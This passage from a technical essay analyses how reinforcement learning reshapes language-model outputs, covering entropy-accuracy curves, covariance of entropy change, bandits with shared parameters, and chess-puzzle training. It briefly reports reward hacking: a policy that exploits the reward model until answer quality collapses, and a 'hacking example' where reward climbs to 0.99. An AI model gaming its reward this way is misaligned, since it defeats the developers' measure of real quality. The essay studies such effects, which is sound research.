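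The direction of change in such a forecast depends only on the sign of g. Predicting it correctly shows that behaviours the grader favours tend to spread, which is a modest test of the equation. Predicting the size of the change is harder. *Reflection* shows predicted ranges beside the observed rates in a plot, but it doesn't quantify the prediction error or discuss any failed forecasts.

Other results from the same training show where the equations could predict wrongly. Some tool-use tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on them, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection reduced this habit by adding two penalties to the reward for conversations. The behaviour equation uses only the reward that a behaviour earns, so it has no term for a habit carried over from one kind of task to another.

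Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its conversational SFT examples to make it shorter and less formulaic. This didn't change the model's initial score on an in-house conversation test, but the score then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning. The reward equation could explain this if the rewritten examples increased the spread of rewards, but Reflection doesn't report the spread.

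In an early version of the conversation training, the score on that test peaked and then collapsed because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. An equation for the reward cannot predict this collapse, since the exploit raises the reward while the answers get worse.

### Entropy and reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, used a single quantity to predict performance: the entropy H of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over its answers. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Entropy fell almost to zero while accuracy rose and then levelled off. The first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. A curve with two fitted coefficients,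 a and b, described the relation closely:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on the test problems, and exp(H) is the number of equally likely options that would have entropy H. Under the formula, accuracy rises linearly as this effective number of options falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when only one option remains. According to a summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), coefficients fitted on the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

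The theory behind the fall in entropy starts from the softmax formula. The derivative of entropy with respect to one logit is −π(a)(log π(a) + H), so a small update changes entropy by

ΔH ≈ −Σ_a π(a) (log π(a) + H) Δθ(a) = −Cov(log π(a), Δθ(a))

where the covariance is over arms drawn from the policy. Raising an arm's logit lowers entropy if the arm's probability is above exp(−H) and raises it otherwise. Entropy therefore falls when updates mainly favour options that are already common. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy and stayed mostly positive throughout training.

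The covariance formula explains why entropy falls but does not imply the exponential curve relating reward to entropy. In a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, if the better arm starts at probability 0.1, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 when both arms are equally likely, then returns to 0.33 when the better arm reaches 0.9. Entropy is therefore the same at average rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. A single curve can fit only if entropy falls throughout the run, which is more likely when the model already gives good options most of the probability.

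The predicted ceiling can also be wrong. In the hacking example, a curve of this form through the points at t = 10 and t = 50 has a ceiling of about 0.85, but the policy later earns 0.99 by hacking. Its entropy rises from about 0.3 to 0.7 on the way.

Cui and colleagues limit their curve to training without entropy control, and they propose two methods of controlling entropy. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small random selection of tokens with high covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the reinforcement learning library verl, gives an average improvement over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The ceiling therefore depends on the training method as well as on the model and data.

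The earlier experiment in which Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained only on mistakes is an exception that involved no deliberate entropy control. Accuracy on MATH rose by 12.5 points with little change in entropy, whereas a curve of the form above would require a clear fall. This shows that entropy does not always need to fall for performance to rise, although *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites the formula to explain why the two happen together. Falling entropy can also have a drawback that accuracy does not measure. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more had less reliable confidence in their answers.

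The covariance formula holds for any small change in the logits, but predicting that change from the advantages requires a further assumption. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that every option has its own logit when it derives the entropy change, and *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) makes the same assumption for the natural gradient. In a network, however, the change in one option's logit also depends on the other options' advantages.

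### Arms that share parameters

Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, studied the simplest bandit with shared parameters. Each arm has a fixed list of numbers, its features, and its logit is the sum of these features multiplied by the learner's parameters. If φ(a) is the feature vector of arm a, the exact gradient changes the logit of arm b by

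η Σ_a (φ(a)·φ(b)) π(a) (r(a) − V)

The dot product φ(a)·φ(b) measures how much an update to arm a's logit changes arm b's logit. With separate logits, it is 1 if a and b are the same arm and 0 otherwise. A negative value means raising one arm's logit lowers the other's.

Lin and colleagues compare two bandits with four arms and two shared parameters, x and y. The bandits are identical except that the second and third arms swap features.

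| Reward | Features in the first bandit | Features in the second bandit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 8 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 7 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 6 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

With a suitable learning rate, the exact gradient reaches the best arm from every starting point in the first bandit, but in the second it fails from some starting points at any learning rate.

Starting from x = 3 and y = 3 illustrates the failure. In the second bandit, the logits of the four arms, from best to worst, are −2y, y, −x and 2x. The worst arm starts with 95% of the probability and the second-best with almost all the rest, so the average reward is 6.09. The best arm has the largest advantage, +2.9, but its probability is only about 0.000006. The second-best arm's advantage is +1.9, but its much higher probability gives it a larger effect on the update. It raises y by 0.09η, which lowers the best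 arm's logit by 0.18η. As y keeps growing, the second-best arm gains most of the probability, while the best arm becomes less likely than either of the two worst.

The earlier proof of convergence relied on the best arm's logit never falling. In the second bandit, the push on the second-best arm lowers the best arm's logit. The plateau near the second-best arm is then permanent, even if the gradients are exact and the best arm starts with positive probability.

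The cause is not simply that two parameters are too few to represent the rewards. In another pair of examples, both bandits can represent the rewards exactly, yet one converges from every start and the other does not. Lin and colleagues give two conditions for three arms with different rewards. First, some setting of the parameters must rank the arms' logits in the order of their rewards. Second,

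(φ(2) − φ(3))·(φ(1) − φ(3)) > 0

where arm 1 is the best and arm 3 the worst. This means that raising the second-best arm relative to the worst also raises the best relative to the worst. With a small enough learning rate, these conditions guarantee that the exact gradient finds the best arm. If either condition is missing, there are counterexamples. Lin and colleagues also prove convergence for more arms and for sampled updates, under stronger conditions on the features.

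These theorems do not directly cover language models, whose features change during training, but they show that knowing the rewards and starting probabilities may not be enough to predict which arm the probability concentrates on. A forecaster would also need to know how much an update on one answer changes the probabilities of the others.

A small model of Reflection's unnecessary questions shows the size of the effect. Suppose the tendency to ask a question has a separate parameter for tool tasks, another for conversations, and one that both share. The model starts by asking in 10% of answers to each. Asking earns 1 more than not asking in tool tasks and 0.2 less in conversations. If both kinds of task count equally, the conversation logit changes by

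0.09 × 1 − 2 × 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.054

per unit of training time. The model asks more often in conversations even though asking lowers its reward there. With equal starting shares, the penalty in conversations has to exceed half the benefit in tool tasks before the habit starts to decline. Once the model almost always asks in tool tasks, that push fades and even the small penalty eventually reduces the habit. A run can end before then.

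In the Alice and Bob experiment, training on questions with one label also changed the answers to questions with the other. *Revisiting Entropy* similarly found that entropy fell on prompts from domains not used in training, though more slowly than on prompts from the training domain.

### Right and wrong moves in chess

Researchers can rarely measure the probability a language model gives to every reasonable answer. Chess puzzles make this possible because each position has a limited number of legal moves and each puzzle has a known solution. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. The reward was 1 if the model played the whole solution correctly and 0 otherwise.

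They first tested whether reinforcement learning had simply sharpened the earlier policy by raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling. The policy did become sharper on average, but the fit was only moderate and the best power varied widely between positions. They then compared each position before and after training and highlighted three kinds of change:

- In ground-truth amplification, the correct move was already among the model's three most likely moves and gained probability.
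- In tail discovery, the correct move rose from a probability below 5% into the top three.
- In wrong-mode amplification, the correct move stayed outside the top three and the model's preferred wrong move gained probability.

Ground-truth amplification was most common on easy puzzles. Tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification became more common on hard ones. Pass@1 improved throughout, while pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

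In a bandit model, each move can be an arm. The table compares the findings with what the exact gradient can produce if every position has its own logits.

| Finding | Possible with separate logits? |
|---|---|
| A common correct move gains probability | Yes |
| A rare correct move reaches the top three | Yes, but it can take a long time |
| The most common wrong move gains probability | No |
| Pass@1 rises while pass@16 stays almost flat | Yes, if the remaining puzzles are almost never solved |
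| Pass@16 falls | No |

The third result follows from the rule for wrong answers. Every wrong move earns 0, and the logit of the most common one is pushed down the most. Rarer wrong moves can gain some of its probability for a while, but the most common one cannot gain probability. GRPO's scaling does not change this, and a sampled group in which every answer is wrong produces no update. Unlike the noisy checkers in the previous section, the chess grader does not reward wrong moves by mistake. Noise in training could still raise the probability of the most common wrong move in some positions, but on average its logit would fall relative to the others.

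Shared parameters offer a more direct explanation. Suppose that capturing a piece is correct in 90% of positions and wrong in the rest, and that the model has a single logit for captures because it cannot tell the positions apart. It starts by capturing 60% of the time and otherwise plays a second move, which is correct whenever the capture is wrong. Training raises the capture logit because captures are right more often than wrong. Average pass@1 rises from 0.58 to 0.90, but the model's success rate in the exceptional positions falls from 40% to zero. Average pass@16 falls from almost 1 to 0.90.

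This reproduces both wrong-mode amplification and falling pass@16. It is uncertain whether it explains the chess models, because the measurements show how the probabilities changed but not which training puzzles changed them. A test could compare updates from different puzzles to see whether rewarding a type of move on easy positions also raises its probability on hard positions where it is wrong.

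Shen and colleagues also predicted puzzle performance after reinforcement learning without tracking individual moves. They compared models of different sizes at different stages of pretraining and measured how well each predicted moves in held-out human games. Models with lower prediction error tended to perform better on puzzles after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the lowest reinforcement learning budget and 0.99 at the highest. The gain from each tenfold increase in that budget also grew with the amount of pretraining data, with a correlation of 0.84. A language model with one billion parameters trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

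The bandit suggests that the gains may be faster because longer pretraining makes correct moves less rare, so they receive larger updates from the start. But a developer can't use the bandit to calculate the starting probabilities of particular moves from an average prediction error. The pretraining measurements can therefore help a developer estimate how much a model will improve overall, even when the developer can't tell from them in which positions training will strengthen a mistake.
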